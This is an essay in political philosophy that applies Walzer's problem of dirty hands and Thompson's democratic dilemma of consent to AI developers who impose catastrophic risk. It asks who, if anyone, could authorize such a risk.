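# Who could authorize catastrophic AI risk? Dennis Thompson's democratic account of dirty hands applied to AI companies

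## Dirty hands in politics and Thompson's democratic version

In political philosophy, a leader gets dirty hands by doing something that wrongs someone but is still right because every alternative is worse. The phrase comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which a Communist leader admits he has plunged his hands "in filth and blood" and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Machiavelli had already advised rulers in the sixteenth century to learn how not to be good. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form in *Political Action* (1973), and most of the later debate starts from his examples.

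In 1987 another American political theorist, Dennis Thompson, argued that this debate had left out the citizens. Elected leaders act on behalf of other people and ought to have their consent. When leaders do have it, Thompson held, citizens share the guilt for a justified wrong. He was writing about governments, but his argument may now apply to private companies building AI systems that some of their own executives think could kill enormous numbers of people. These companies say the alternative would be worse. If such a wrong needs the consent of others, someone has to be in a position to give it.

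### Two politicians

Walzer's more dramatic example takes place during a long colonial war. A politician who has always opposed the war wins office by promising peace and decolonization, and goes straight to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. He arrives during a terrorist campaign and must first decide whether to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within twenty-four hours. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily when he ran for office. He orders it anyway, for the sake of the people who might otherwise die.

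Walzer thinks the politician was right to give the order and also "committed a moral crime" by giving it. Augustine wrote of a soldier who grieves over killing in a just war, which Augustine considered sad but not wrong. The politician thinks torture is wrong, so sadness is not enough, and people can expect him to acknowledge his guilt and bear it. Walzer sets aside whether the prisoner had any part in the bombings. If he did, he might deserve punishment, but not torture.

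In the other, much more ordinary example, a decent candidate is running in an election that he ought to win, but he can't win without making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organizer who can deliver votes. In return, the boss would get contracts for school construction over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals, and he may wonder whether he is tempted by this one for the sake of the cause or his own career. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the supporters should hope he overcomes his scruples. They should also want him in particular to make the deal. Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, cites a practical reason for this preference from the philosopher Bernard Williams: only people who are reluctant to do such things have much chance of not doing them when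 there is no need.

Walzer stresses that both men chose a line of work that involves such decisions, and he thinks people probably have a right to stay out of it if they can. The candidate gave up that right by running, because he made a commitment to everyone who thought the election important that he would try to win. Walzer accepts that people can also dirty their hands in private life, but he concentrates on politics because politicians claim to act for others while also serving themselves, and because they rule over those others and use violence against them.

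Walzer calls the act wrong, even though it was the best thing to do, because of how people treat moral rules when they break them for good cause. They still regard the rule, such as the one against torture, as binding. Their defence is partly a justification, which denies fault, and partly an excuse, which admits it. Walzer cites Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind," in which Hamlet offers the kindness as his justification but doesn't claim that he has stopped being cruel. A dirty-handed act is likewise justified, or even required, as the lesser evil, but it still wrongs someone.

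Philosophers disagree about how high the stakes must be for a case to count as dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reports that Walzer later reserved the term for a "supreme emergency", in which a whole community faces destruction. His main example became the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked close. By that standard, the deal with the ward boss and the torture no longer qualify. Wendt uses a lower threshold and would count some justified lies to voters.

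### Replies that deny the paradox

Many philosophers deny that any act in these stories is both right and wrong. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think the politician simply chose correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai Nielsen holds that a person who faces two evils should always choose the lesser one, and may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Other consequentialists add that the feeling is useful because people who have it are reluctant to break good rules. Walzer answered this well by arguing that a politician who came to believe his guilt was merely useful would no longer have a reason to feel it.

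Absolutists avoid the paradox in the opposite way. If torture or the intentional killing of innocent people is never permissible, whatever the consequences, then the politician should refuse, and does no wrong by refusing. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all defended such prohibitions. But absolutists must then justify the refusal to the people in the apartment buildings, and Walzer later complained that, at the point of disaster, they refuse to think about what disaster means.

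Wendt makes the idea less mysterious by suggesting that a moral duty can hold against modest gains and still give way when enough is at stake. Someone who breaks into a stranger's car because there is no other way to reach a hospital may act permissibly, but still owes the owner some compensation. That debt is what remains of the wrong. Wendt thinks this case is too mild to count as dirty hands, but it has the same structure. Skeptics object that this account leaves out the guilt, which they regard as central to dirty hands. But it shows how a justified act can leave a victim with a claim, and Thompson's argument doesn't seem to need more than that. In *Political Ethics*, Thompson (2018) maintains that the underlying problem about means and ends persists whether or not anyone regards it as a paradox.

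### Thompson's dilemma of consent

Walzer ends his essay with the question of punishment. He thinks a leader with dirty hands should be punished in some way, and he is drawn to the Russian terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution as the completion of what they did. But politicians have no executioner waiting for them, and Walzer can find no authority to entrust with punishing them except the priest in the confessional.

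In "Democratic Dirty Hands", a chapter of *Political Ethics and Public Office*, Thompson argues that earlier writers missed the difference democracy makes because they worked out the problem with kings and princes in mind, and later revolutionaries. An elected official has only the authority that citizens have given. Thompson builds a dilemma from this, in a passage quoted in Stephen de Wijze's *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*. Officials in a democracy ought to act with the consent of citizens, so for any wrong they are about to commit, either they have that consent or they don't.

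If officials have the citizens' consent, they are, in Thompson's phrase, "not uniquely guilty". They acted for the citizens and, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "not only in our name but on our principles". *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, J. Patrick Dobel's 1988 review of Thompson's book, explains that all citizens then share the guilt and whatever obligations come with it. Leaders no longer have to atone for everyone as scapegoats, and attention moves to what the public owes the people it has wronged. Dobel welcomed both changes but worried that spreading the blame would dilute the leader's own responsibility.

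Officials who act without consent commit what Thompson calls "a further wrong", on top of the wrong to the victim, because they violate the democratic process. This gives the citizens in whose name they acted a complaint of their own. Thompson adds that such officials "cast doubt on the justifiability of the decision itself", a point that is less obvious and probably more important. A terrible act is a case of dirty hands only if it was the lesser evil. In a democracy, citizens should judge whether it was by openly debating the facts and the alternatives, and an official who deceives them takes away what they need to do so. As de Wijze reads the passage, it then becomes very hard, perhaps impossible, to tell whether the official did wrong in order to do right. The official may have been correct that there was no better option, but nobody else can check.

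Thompson was blunter in 2018, when he wrote that if a leader's decision lacks democratic legitimacy, people should treat it as an abuse of power and not as a moral dilemma. For decisions that do have legitimacy, he thinks the open questions are how citizens can hold leaders to account when secrecy was warranted, and how citizens and the state should compensate the victims.

Both of Walzer's politicians look worse by this standard. The candidate's deal with the ward boss presumably works only if voters don't hear of it, and it corrupts the election through which they would give their consent. The torture is harder to classify. The voters chose a man who had denounced torture, so it is a stretch to say that they agreed to it in advance, and with twenty-four hours left he can hardly ask them. Thompson does allow officials to act in secret in some cases. According to Dobel, he wants governments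 to decide beforehand when secrecy is legitimate, limit how long it lasts, put it under oversight, and open the records later. This allows retrospective accountability, in which citizens judge a decision, and punish it if necessary, after officials have taken it. The politician in the colonial capital could at least tell the public what he had ordered. But Dobel notes that retrospective accountability comes only after the damage.

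David Shugarman and Maureen Ramsay go further than Thompson. They hold that dirty hands cannot be democratic, because officials who deceive citizens or subvert elections undermine the democracy they claim to protect. Nick (2019), in *In Defence of Democratic Dirty Hands*, replies that people in a democracy hold many conflicting values, so politics will sometimes force a choice in which one of them suffers. de Wijze argues that emergencies can demand a response before there is time for wide and open consultation. Thompson accepts that elected officials will sometimes have to break ordinary moral rules, but he denies that they can settle the matter with their own consciences. Kirby (2023), in *The Institutional Laundry*, counts him among a growing number of writers who think the public shares its officials' dirty hands, although other philosophers doubt that voting amounts to the right kind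 of consent.

### Catastrophic AI risk and the lesser-evil claim

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This includes cases where people do the killing, for instance with a weapon that an AI system helped them design. A permanent loss of control might not kill anyone at first, but people would no longer be able to correct or shut down the systems their societies depended on.

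The developers of the most capable AI models have discussed this danger openly. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies kept building. One reason some developers give is that building powerful AI themselves is the lesser evil, because it is coming whatever any single company does and less careful rivals would otherwise build it. Anthropic describes its own position as a calculated bet along these lines in the constitution it published for its model Claude.

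The claim is true only if rivals would go ahead regardless, the developer is more careful than they are in ways that change the outcome, and the gain from that care exceeds the harm the developer does by speeding up the race. Each of these conditions is open to dispute. Whether or not the claim is true or the people who make it are sincere, the reasoning is close to what Walzer described. His politicians work among competitors who are ready to lie and cheat, and those competitors set the terms. His ward boss example even includes the thought that a person with scruples should be the one to make the deal.

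The cases also differ in ways that make consent more pressing. Walzer's politician is certain to harm one prisoner, whereas a developer imposes a chance of harm on everybody alive. In the colonial capital, the disaster happens if the politician refuses to act, but building a dangerous AI system might cause the disaster its builder hopes to make less likely. The politician has twenty-four hours, while developers work on these systems for years, which weakens any excuse that there was no time to ask for consent.

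Whether a company's decision can be a dirty-handed act is a separate question. If it can, Thompson's dilemma applies, and the developer either has consent or commits a further wrong by going ahead. A president who claims to have chosen the lesser evil can at least point to an electorate, but it is much less clear whom a company could point to.

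## What authorization is and what it does for those who are harmed

People use the word "consent" for two different things. A patient who agrees to an operation gives up the complaint she would otherwise have against the surgeon for cutting her open. A landlord who tells his agent to change the locks on a tenant also consents, but he gives up no complaint. His consent makes the lockout his act as well as the agent's, so the tenant, who agreed to nothing, has a complaint against both of them.

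The patient's consent is a waiver, by which a person gives up the complaint against having to face a harm. The landlord's consent is authorization. As a principal, he approves an agent's act in a way that makes it his own, so he shares responsibility for it. One person can do both at once, as the patient does if she also hired the surgeon, but only the tenant can waive the tenant's complaint.

Authorization, as Thompson describes it, involves the leader and the citizens, not the victim. A leader who acts "with our consent" makes citizens co-authors of the act. In his 2018 encyclopedia entry, Thompson writes that the leader has the citizens' "implicit approval", yet he still treats compensation for the victims as an open question. That question would hardly be open if the citizens' approval had settled the victims' complaint.

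De Wijze argues that politicians who break a moral rule with the citizens' knowledge and express authority haven't undermined any democratic value, so the special problem of democratic dirty hands disappears. They may still have dirty hands in the older sense, because they have done something that ordinary morality forbids. In Thompson's terms, consent removes the further wrong to the citizens but not the original wrong to the victim.

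Authorization does improve the victim's position in one respect. Kirby borrows from the law of agency, in which a principal agrees to the relationship, controls the agent and gives the instructions. If the agent does wrong within those instructions, the principal can be legally culpable, not just liable to pay. An insurer, by contrast, pays for a doctor's malpractice without being to blame for it. Kirby thinks dirty hands require "morally owning the action, not merely owning the consequences". The victim of an authorized wrong can therefore blame the principal as well as the agent and ask both to make amends.

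Nick (2025), in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, argues that officials can owe amends even for an act that was right, which some people doubt. She uses a case from Northern Ireland. On 31 July 1972, three car bombs killed nine people in Claudy. The police suspected a Catholic priest, James Chesney, but never questioned him. A Police Ombudsman's report in 2010 concluded that the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a cardinal and the chief constable had conspired to cover up his suspected involvement, and the church quietly moved him to the Republic of Ireland. Arresting a priest might have made the violence worse, so the officials may have chosen the lesser evil. Nick argues that they would still owe reparations to the survivors and the families, because they knew their choice would do these people lasting harm. She cites the philosopher David Miller's example of a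 careful pedestrian who stumbles and knocks someone over, and who should be the first to help even though he isn't at fault.

### When the authorizers are the victims and when they aren't

In Thompson's account, officials need the consent of citizens because citizens are the source of their authority. He doesn't say that the people who approve a wrong must be the ones who will suffer from it. Walzer's captured rebel presumably has no vote in the country whose leader orders his torture, but Thompson's dilemma still applies to that leader. When Thompson lists what matters in judging a political deception, he includes the identity of its victims, who may be "other governments" or "all citizens". He lists separately whether anyone could approve the deception in advance or discover it later. Another government can be a victim without being one of the principals.

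Suppose a country's citizens debate whether their finance minister may deny that a devaluation is coming, because an honest answer would set off a run on the currency. A large majority approves. Some years later a minister tells the lie, and people who trusted it lose part of their savings. These victims belong to the electorate that approved the lie. Those who voted yes authorized it and arguably also waived their complaint against it. If majority decisions bind everyone, the minister had the authority of the whole electorate, including those who voted no. But the no voters still have their complaint, because a majority can authorize an act on behalf of a group but each person has to waive their own complaint. Thompson relies on citizens' assent to the outcomes of a legitimate process, yet someone can accept that a decision is binding and still object to what it did to them.

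De Wijze imagines a case in which the victims are not the people who authorize the harm. An entire electorate votes for a humanitarian intervention abroad, knowing that it will cause heavy casualties and suffering among innocent people. It is hard to think of a more complete authorization, since the voters know what they are approving, could refuse, and make the decision themselves. But the foreign civilians who die in the bombing have not waived any of their rights.

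Requiring that the authorizers include the victims, or at least speak for them, therefore extends Thompson's view. His text offers some support for this. He wants public debate to test whether an act really is the lesser evil, and people who will suffer none of the harm are likely to underrate it. But his argument about where officials get their authority doesn't by itself justify the requirement, which also needs something like the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

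Catastrophic AI risk has features of both cases. The people who approved it would almost certainly be risk-bearers (people the catastrophe would harm), but only a small fraction of them. A person who knowingly accepts the risk may waive their own complaint. If they also have some authority over the developer, they may authorize what it does, but everyone else would still have a complaint.

### Approval before, afterwards and by default

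Authorization is clearest when people approve a single act before it happens, because they can examine the proposal and turn it down. De Wijze agrees this is the best option when there is time, but adds that officials may defeat their own plan by announcing it.

People can also approve a class of acts. De Wijze reports that the philosopher Sissela Bok accepts official deception in a democracy only if the appropriate institutions have debated it and consented to it beforehand. Her example is the police, who may deceive criminals to catch them because the law allows and regulates the practice, though nobody asks the public about each undercover operation. This kind of approval is worth something only if the class is narrow enough for people to know what they are agreeing to. Citizens know a good deal about what will happen under a law that lets officers pose as drug buyers, but almost nothing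 about what will happen under one that lets officials do whatever security requires.

If there was no time for either, citizens can fall back on retrospective accountability, which S. L. Sutherland defends. She accepts that officials may have to bypass deliberation in an emergency, but holds, in a passage Nick quotes, that the missing debates "can still be undertaken after the event". She wants formal public processes, since a leader's private remorse gives citizens no part in the matter. De Wijze mentions a select committee, a criminal trial, or a politician who reveals what happened and stands for re-election. He also warns that whoever judges the official would need to reconstruct the threat, the official's intentions and the damage to democracy, and will sometimes let the guilty go and punish people who did choose the lesser evil.

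Judging an act is also different from authorizing it. Kirby explains that a principal who learns of an agent's unauthorized act and fails to disavow it may ratify it, which makes the act the principal's own. A public inquiry can end in ratification, or it can end in condemnation, in which case the act remains the official's own. Until the inquiry ends, an official who promises to answer for everything later has offered accountability but doesn't have authorization.

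This is a serious limitation for catastrophic AI risk. If a developer's gamble ended in human extinction, nobody would be left to hold the inquiry. If it turned out well, the people holding the inquiry would already know that it had, and they would be somewhat tempted to treat good luck as good judgment.

The weakest candidate is acquiescence, in which people know about an act and do nothing. Thompson's phrase "implicit approval" can sound like this, but silence is poor evidence of approval when people have no effective way to object or expect objecting to be useless. Kirby distinguishes agency from complicity. Someone who knowingly supports another person's wrong can share the blame without having instructed or controlled anyone, as an employee can be complicit in what a company does. *In Our Name* (Beerbohm 2012) treats complicity as a hazard of democratic citizenship. A public that knew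 about a dangerous project and did nothing might deserve some blame, but that wouldn't amount to permission. A developer that pointed to its millions of customers would show at most that they were complicit.

### What secrecy does to approval

In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) described a dilemma of accountability. He wrote that "some democratic policies require secrecy" because publicity would make them less effective or impossible. Yet people cannot authorize what officials won't let them know about. Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden, quotes Thompson on the first point and cites him for the second.

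In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) asks whether the need for secrecy can make up for the missing authorization. One of the two main reasons governments give for needing secrecy is the survival of the state. Poland refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory between 2002 and 2004, and argued that its security depended on cooperation with the United States. The other reason is the capacity to govern. The British government withheld the minutes of March 2003 Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq because, it said, ministers must be able to challenge each other in private.

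Mokrosinska argues that neither reason makes secrecy legitimate, even where secrecy really is necessary. When a democratic government claims necessity, it claims to step outside the moral and legal principles its authority depends on, so necessity can't also be a source of that authority. Secrecy also stops debate when citizens most need it, because they may disagree about whether there is an emergency. Before Edward Snowden leaked details of the US National Security Agency's surveillance program, the public had no chance to discuss how much privacy it would trade for how much security. Mokrosinska claims only that necessity isn't enough to make executive secrecy legitimate, which leaves room for secrets that citizens have approved in some other way.

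Mokrosinska adds that a state which acts beyond its authority may still be "vindicated", whereas Thompson would treat the same act as an abuse of power. Her position seems more accurate about an official who exceeds his authority and saves a city, because he hasn't behaved like an official who took a bribe. But vindication doesn't turn an act that citizens knew nothing about into one they authorized.

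Secrecy affects the forms of approval differently. People who don't know the secret cannot approve the single act, but they can still approve a class of acts if the rule is public and only its applications are hidden. Retrospective accountability has to wait until somebody finds out. In the Claudy case that took 38 years, and Chesney had been dead for 30 of them. People cannot even acquiesce in something they have never heard of. Secrecy also weakens elections, because, as *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out, they work as oversight only if voters and rival candidates have the information they need to judge the incumbent.

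The philosopher Martin Hollis was less worried about this. He thought that citizens license politicians to pursue the good, that politicians can succeed "only if they operate partly beyond our ken and our control", and that when politicians' hands get dirty, so do the citizens'. Kirby notes that several other writers agree that general approval in advance can cover secret acts, while Thompson is more cautious because citizens don't control what they can't see. Thompson's caution seems right. Hollis's license makes sense for a known type of work, such as espionage under a published law. But if citizens neither know what the agents do nor control it, it is harder to see them as principals, because they have done little more than lend their name.

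### The debt collector and the dissenters

C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands, doubts that ordinary democratic authority extends to terrible acts. He is responding partly to David Archard, who argues that citizens authorize politicians through a division of labor. On Archard's view, governing is a specialized task, and the people who do it have moral permissions and duties that others lack. Coady replies that approving a purpose doesn't mean approving every means to it. A creditor who hires a debt collector, for example, hasn't agreed that the collector may torture the debtor, even if torture is the only way to recover a large debt.

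A defender of Archard could say that the stakes in politics are much higher. Coady answers that few political decisions are momentous enough to free politicians from the moral limits that bind everyone else. He adds that dirty-handed acts are often illegal, or contrary to the policies on which the leader won election, so it is odd to say that voters approved them. This is a good objection to open-ended mandates, and it fits agency law, under which principals are presumed not to authorize their agents to break the general law. The objection is less effective against specific approval. A creditor who told the collector to use torture would have authorized it, and the debtor's complaint would be just as strong and would apply to both of them.

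Coady also thinks Thompson assumes too much agreement among citizens. He imagines leaders who torture an innocent child to make the child's parent reveal where a bomb is. Citizens who think leaders should violate their deepest principles in such a case share the guilt. But some citizens will think the torture should never have happened, and others will think it was simply right, with no guilt to share. Coady finds it implausible that people in either group have dirty hands merely because they are citizens.

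De Wijze argues that every citizen, including those who dissented, must contribute to restitution for the victims, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady accepts that dissenters may have a duty to help repair the damage and to criticize the decision, but he bases it on their membership in the community rather than on guilt. His version is more convincing, because a person can owe a share of the restitution without having done anything wrong. A majority vote may therefore oblige dissenters to contribute, but it is doubtful that the vote makes them the act's moral authors in the full sense that Thompson's phrase "on our principles" suggests.

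Even citizens who do approve may be less guilty than the leader. Archard holds that they have the same kind of dirt on their hands but less of it, because politicians choose the act themselves, are closer to it and can misjudge it. De Wijze is inclined to agree with Archard rather than with the simpler view, which he attributes to Hollis, that the public's hands are as dirty as the politician's. If Archard is right, authorization makes more people responsible without excusing the agent, so a developer with excellent authorization would still bear the most responsibility.

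### Whether dirty hands can be democratic at all

Shugarman and Ramsay reject the idea of democratic dirty hands, but for different reasons. Shugarman draws on Martin Luther King's view that the means must be as pure as the ends, because bad means can't produce good ends. He thinks democracy requires citizens to take an active part in decisions, and that a leader who lies to them for their own good turns them into spectators and becomes the judge of his own case. Ramsay's objection is more practical. She would allow a dirty-handed act only if it served a good enough end, had no better alternative, did less harm than good and was likely to work. She argues that such acts in a democracy never meet these conditions, because politicians are prone to bias and self-deception when they judge their own reasons, and because the damage to consent and accountability is itself a large harm.

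Nick answers Shugarman with the story of the Thirteenth Amendment as the film *Lincoln* tells it. To abolish slavery, Lincoln misleads both wings of his party about peace talks and has jobs offered to defeated Democrats in return for their votes. These methods are undemocratic, but they produce a country far more democratic than one that keeps millions of people enslaved. Nick answers Ramsay by imagining an official in charge of ballot boxes in Germany in 1932 who could keep the Nazis from becoming the strongest party by letting someone stuff the boxes. Nick thinks this fraud would have harmed democracy less than the dictatorship that followed.

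Both examples show that an undemocratic act can be the lesser evil, but not that anyone authorized it. German voters didn't agree to have their ballots outnumbered by false ones, and the official couldn't have asked them without giving the plan away. The German example also depends on hindsight. In 1932 the official would have had only his own forecast to go on, and Ramsay's worry about self-deception applies to that kind of forecast. So Nick has a good reply to the claim that such acts can never be justified, but it doesn't answer Thompson's demand for consent.

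De Wijze's reply better supports the idea of authorization. Shugarman and Sutherland both complain that writers on dirty hands focus on a lone politician making heroic choices. De Wijze answers that this is only a feature of the famous examples, and that committees, legislatures and whole electorates can face the same conflicts. He also notes that Shugarman allows "defensible" dirty hands in extreme cases, such as self-defense or when all other options have failed. If a legislature can openly debate a terrible choice and make it, the process can be democratic even though the act still wrongs someone.

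### Four conditions for an authorizer

The arguments of Thompson and his critics suggest a test with four conditions for deciding who could authorize a catastrophic risk. The test is a reconstruction, since none of them offers one, and Thompson might not accept all of it.

1. The authorizer has standing to speak for the risk-bearers.
2. The authorizer has adequate information about the risk and the alternatives.
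3. The authorizer has the power to refuse.
4. The authorizer is answerable afterwards.

The standing condition goes further beyond Thompson than any other part of the test. His officials need the consent of their own electorate, even if the victims live elsewhere. A company has no electorate, and approval from people who speak only for themselves would give it some co-authors but leave nearly all the risk-bearers without a voice. Standing is much weaker than a power to waive. A legislator can argue for her constituents and vote no on their behalf, but she can't give up their complaints for them. Standing also comes in degrees, since a body may speak for only some of the risk-bearers.

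Authorization requires information because, in Thompson's view, citizens must be able to judge whether an act is the lesser evil, and people can't authorize what they don't know about. An authorizer of AI risk would need the developer's own estimates of the danger, the results of its safety tests, and the evidence that rivals would go ahead anyway. It wouldn't need every technical detail, just as citizens can approve undercover policing without knowing the officers' names. But if the developer withheld its worst test results, any approval it received would be for a safer project than the one it was running.

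The power to refuse comes from a principal's control over an agent. If the project will continue whatever the supposed authorizer says, the developer has only notified someone. A principal needs to be able to tell this developer no, and the developer needs to obey, even if a competitor then carries on. A developer may object that nobody has this power because other companies would build the same systems, but that confuses stopping the technology with stopping one developer.

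Answerability reflects Sutherland's demand for a public reckoning and Thompson's concern for compensation. It applies to the authorizer as well as the developer, since sharing responsibility means little if nobody can hold the authorizer to account. The reckoning for most dirty-handed acts can wait until the outcome is known, but when an act risks extinction, the reckoning has to follow the decision without waiting for the outcome. Someone who approved the training of a dangerous model should have to defend that approval within months, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and again before the next model.

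## Can a company's decision to run a catastrophic risk be a dirty-handed act?

Thompson wrote about people who hold public office. Extending his dilemma to a company that trains AI models takes an argument with three premises:

1. Exposing people to a catastrophic risk wrongs them.
2. A developer that exposes them to one claims to do it for the public good.
3. Anyone who does wrong for the public good needs the public's authorization.

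If all three claims are true, the developer needs the public's authorization. The first concerns risk in general, and philosophers have argued over it since the 1970s. The other two conflate two meanings of acting for the public, so they are harder than they look.

### Gambles that harm nobody

A developer that risks everyone's lives may wrong them even if the catastrophe never comes, as an example in Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* suggests. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith thinks the man has still violated his neighbour's rights. No amount of pleasure could have justified the act, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish him for it.

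A developer has a much better reason than this man does if its lesser-evil claim is true. But a good reason only helps show that the gamble was justified, and a dirty-handed act can be justified and still wrong somebody.

People endanger each other all the time. Even making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Robert Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate a person's rights. If any probability were enough, and rights were absolute, each exposed person would have a veto and nobody could drive a car or light a stove. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways out of this "Paralysis Problem". People might have a right only against risks above some threshold, or they might have a right against all risks, but one that good enough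 reasons can override.

Smith argues that a threshold permits too much. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. The risk is now below the threshold, but it is still wrong for him to point the gun at anyone. A threshold for each person also ignores how many people are in danger. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The river looks better if we compare only the risk to each individual, but dumping the chemical there has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

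McCarthy prefers the second solution, holding that every risk infringes a right, however slightly, and that the infringement is permissible if the reasons for it are strong enough. This handles the river case, since dumping the chemical there infringes a million rights. But it also means that people infringe their neighbours' rights when they make toast, and critics complain that this gives rights very little weight.

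Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal things would have to be for it to happen. When a toaster burns down a house, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, such as faulty wiring. But a revolver with a bullet under the hammer is working normally when it fires, however many empty ones the man might have picked up instead. On this view, a lot depends on what a developer knows about its methods. If it had a well-tested way to control its systems, losing control would be more like the toaster fire. If it trains a powerful system knowing that its methods are unreliable, a catastrophe would need no special explanation.

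How risky an act seems also depends on how it is described. A review of John Oberdiek's book on imposing risk, in the online law journal Jotwell, discusses a subway employee who pushes a passenger onto a train. An injury to someone far down the platform seems extremely improbable until one learns that the passenger is carrying dynamite. "Training another language model" and "training a system that its makers may be unable to stop" can likewise describe the same act.

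### A one percent chance of killing everyone

Suppose a developer's next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 82 million, which is within the range of estimates for the Second World War. Roughly 340 million people live in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, so about 96% of the expected deaths would be in other countries.

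Each person faces about the same risk as if the man with the revolver chose from seventeen six-shooters with one bullet among them. That risk is 5,000 times the threshold of one in 500,000. It is hard to see how any exception that permits making toast and driving could also cover this. A developer could answer by showing that the true probability is far lower. At one in ten billion, the expected number of deaths would be less than one, and the comparison with a toaster would be fair.

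The heads of the leading developers don't talk as if the risk were that small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that also covers outcomes short of extinction. A year later, he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned world leaders that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked about 24 kinds of risk in a scenario where companies and governments had adopted cost-effective precautions. The experts still put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24, and above 10% for five.

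None of these figures measures the chance that a particular model kills everyone, and nobody has a method that could measure it with any confidence. The 1% is an illustration, and it is lower than some estimates from people in the industry. A developer that publicly warns of catastrophe can't easily treat the risk as negligible when someone asks for a say in it.

### Justifying a risk to each person

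Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, approach the first premise differently. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf. This could explain why people accept some risks of harms that nobody may deliberately inflict on them, although Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition*, finds it hard to explain how imposing a risk differs from deliberately inflicting harm.

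Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a disagreement about when people should object to a moral principle. On the ex ante view, they object beforehand and discount each harm by how unlikely they are to suffer it. On the ex post view, they object based on what the principle actually does to people.

Johann Frick's vaccine example favors the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines, only one of which can be made. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. With the second, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and will otherwise be unharmed. Most people would choose the second, even though about a thousand children will die. Beforehand, it is the better bet for every child. Afterwards, each child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg would have, so the ex post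 view seems to require the first vaccine.

AI development differs from Frick's case, in which he stipulates that the two vaccines are the only options. Developers can also wait, cooperate, or ask somebody's permission, and what one of them does affects what its rivals do. A developer would like the cases to be alike, with careless rivals as the virus and itself as the better vaccine, because it would be hard for anyone to object if the only alternative were a larger risk from somebody else.

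Ex ante reasoning also permits some things it shouldn't. Scanlon's example is a rule that forces a tiny, randomly chosen minority to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. The advances in medicine might make the rule a good bet for everyone beforehand, but most people would still reject it. So even if the gamble on AI were in each person's interest, in the sense that they would accept it if asked, that alone wouldn't entitle a company to take it for them.

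The ex post view also has a problem with extinction. If 8.2 billion people each ran a separate 1% risk of death, about 82 million of them would almost certainly die, and each would have a complaint. With a 1% risk of extinction, either everyone is a victim or nobody is. Zameska argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists must give priority to victims who they know will exist over victims who may never exist. By that reasoning, a 1% chance of extinction should presumably count for less than 82 million certain deaths. Many people would say it counts for more, since extinction also ends everything that survivors could have gone on to do.

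Suikkanen's compromise avoids the problem by letting people object both to the harms that a principle causes and to the risks they have to live under. Everyone alive today is then a definite person with a definite complaint, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The developer owes them an answer to that complaint, and there may be a good one.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has proposed what such an answer would look like. He thinks it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers may expose a cyclist to risk on these terms, because the same roads bring her food and, if she needs one, an ambulance. A farmer in Bolivia might also gain from AI, but no arrangement entitles her to a share of the benefits in return for bearing the risk. The first premise therefore seems right for risks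 of this size, at least until developers can point to such an arrangement.

### Acting for the public's benefit and in its name

The second premise is easy to satisfy because it concerns only what developers claim, but it excludes a company that ran the risk purely for money. Smith imagines that the man's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast to play Russian roulette on his neighbour. The man now wants only to eat, not to endanger anybody, and Smith thinks this makes him hardly any better. A developer that gambled with everyone's lives purely for profit would likewise be doing an ordinary wrong, not facing a problem of dirty hands. Mixed motives don't rule out dirty hands, since Walzer's politicians serve themselves as well as others.

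The third premise is the weakest. Thompson argues that public office creates ethical problems because officials "act for us, and they act with others". An executive also acts with others. But "for us" can mean for our benefit or in our name, and Thompson's argument depends on the second meaning. Citizens share a president's guilt because the president is their agent. A stranger who decides to do the public a favor is not the public's agent.

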